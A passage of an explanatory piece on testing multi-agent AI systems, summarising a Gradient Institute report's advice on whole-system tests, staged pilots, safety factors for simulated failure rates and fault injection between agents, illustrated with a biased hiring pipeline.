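One response to this record is to give up on prediction and test only the finished system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government. Because safe agents can still form an unsafe system, their advice is to "test the system, not its components". They argue that failures caused by interaction need time to develop and spread, so tests of single questions and answers will usually miss them.

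Their earlier guidance describes how to run such tests in stages. Developers start with simplified simulations, then use a realistic but isolated environment, then run a small supervised pilot, and finally deploy the system with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous one, developers should find out why before continuing. The guidance also warns that close human supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear once the supervisors leave.

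Because simulations are imperfect, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor. For example, a simulated rate of 2% and a factor of 3 give an estimate of 6% in actual use. They advise a larger factor for more complex environments but give no way to calculate it. A record of registered predictions would help a team choose one. If the team's systems have repeatedly turned out twice as biased as predicted, a factor below 2 is hard to defend.

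The later report describes drawbacks of whole-system tests. The number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of agents, and each test must be repeated many times because the same starting point can lead to different results. Agents and the links between them may also change after deployment. Testers therefore use simplified simulations, and Reid and colleagues describe a wide gap between what testers evaluate and what happens in deployment.

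A more basic weakness is that the result applies to only one configuration. If an employer tests a hiring pipeline and then replaces the ranker, it can't use the old gap of 0.03 to predict the new one, or to tell whether the reader or the approver caused the old one. Measurements of the reader's own bias remain valid, and the approver needs retesting only to the extent that the new ranker's output differs.

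The report recommends a test that partly overcomes this weakness. Developers inject faults at the handoffs between agents, such as corrupted messages or contradictory results, and record whether the system contains, amplifies or recovers from them. If the fault is a biased message and developers record every agent's reaction, the test also measures the gains they need to predict how the next configuration will behave.
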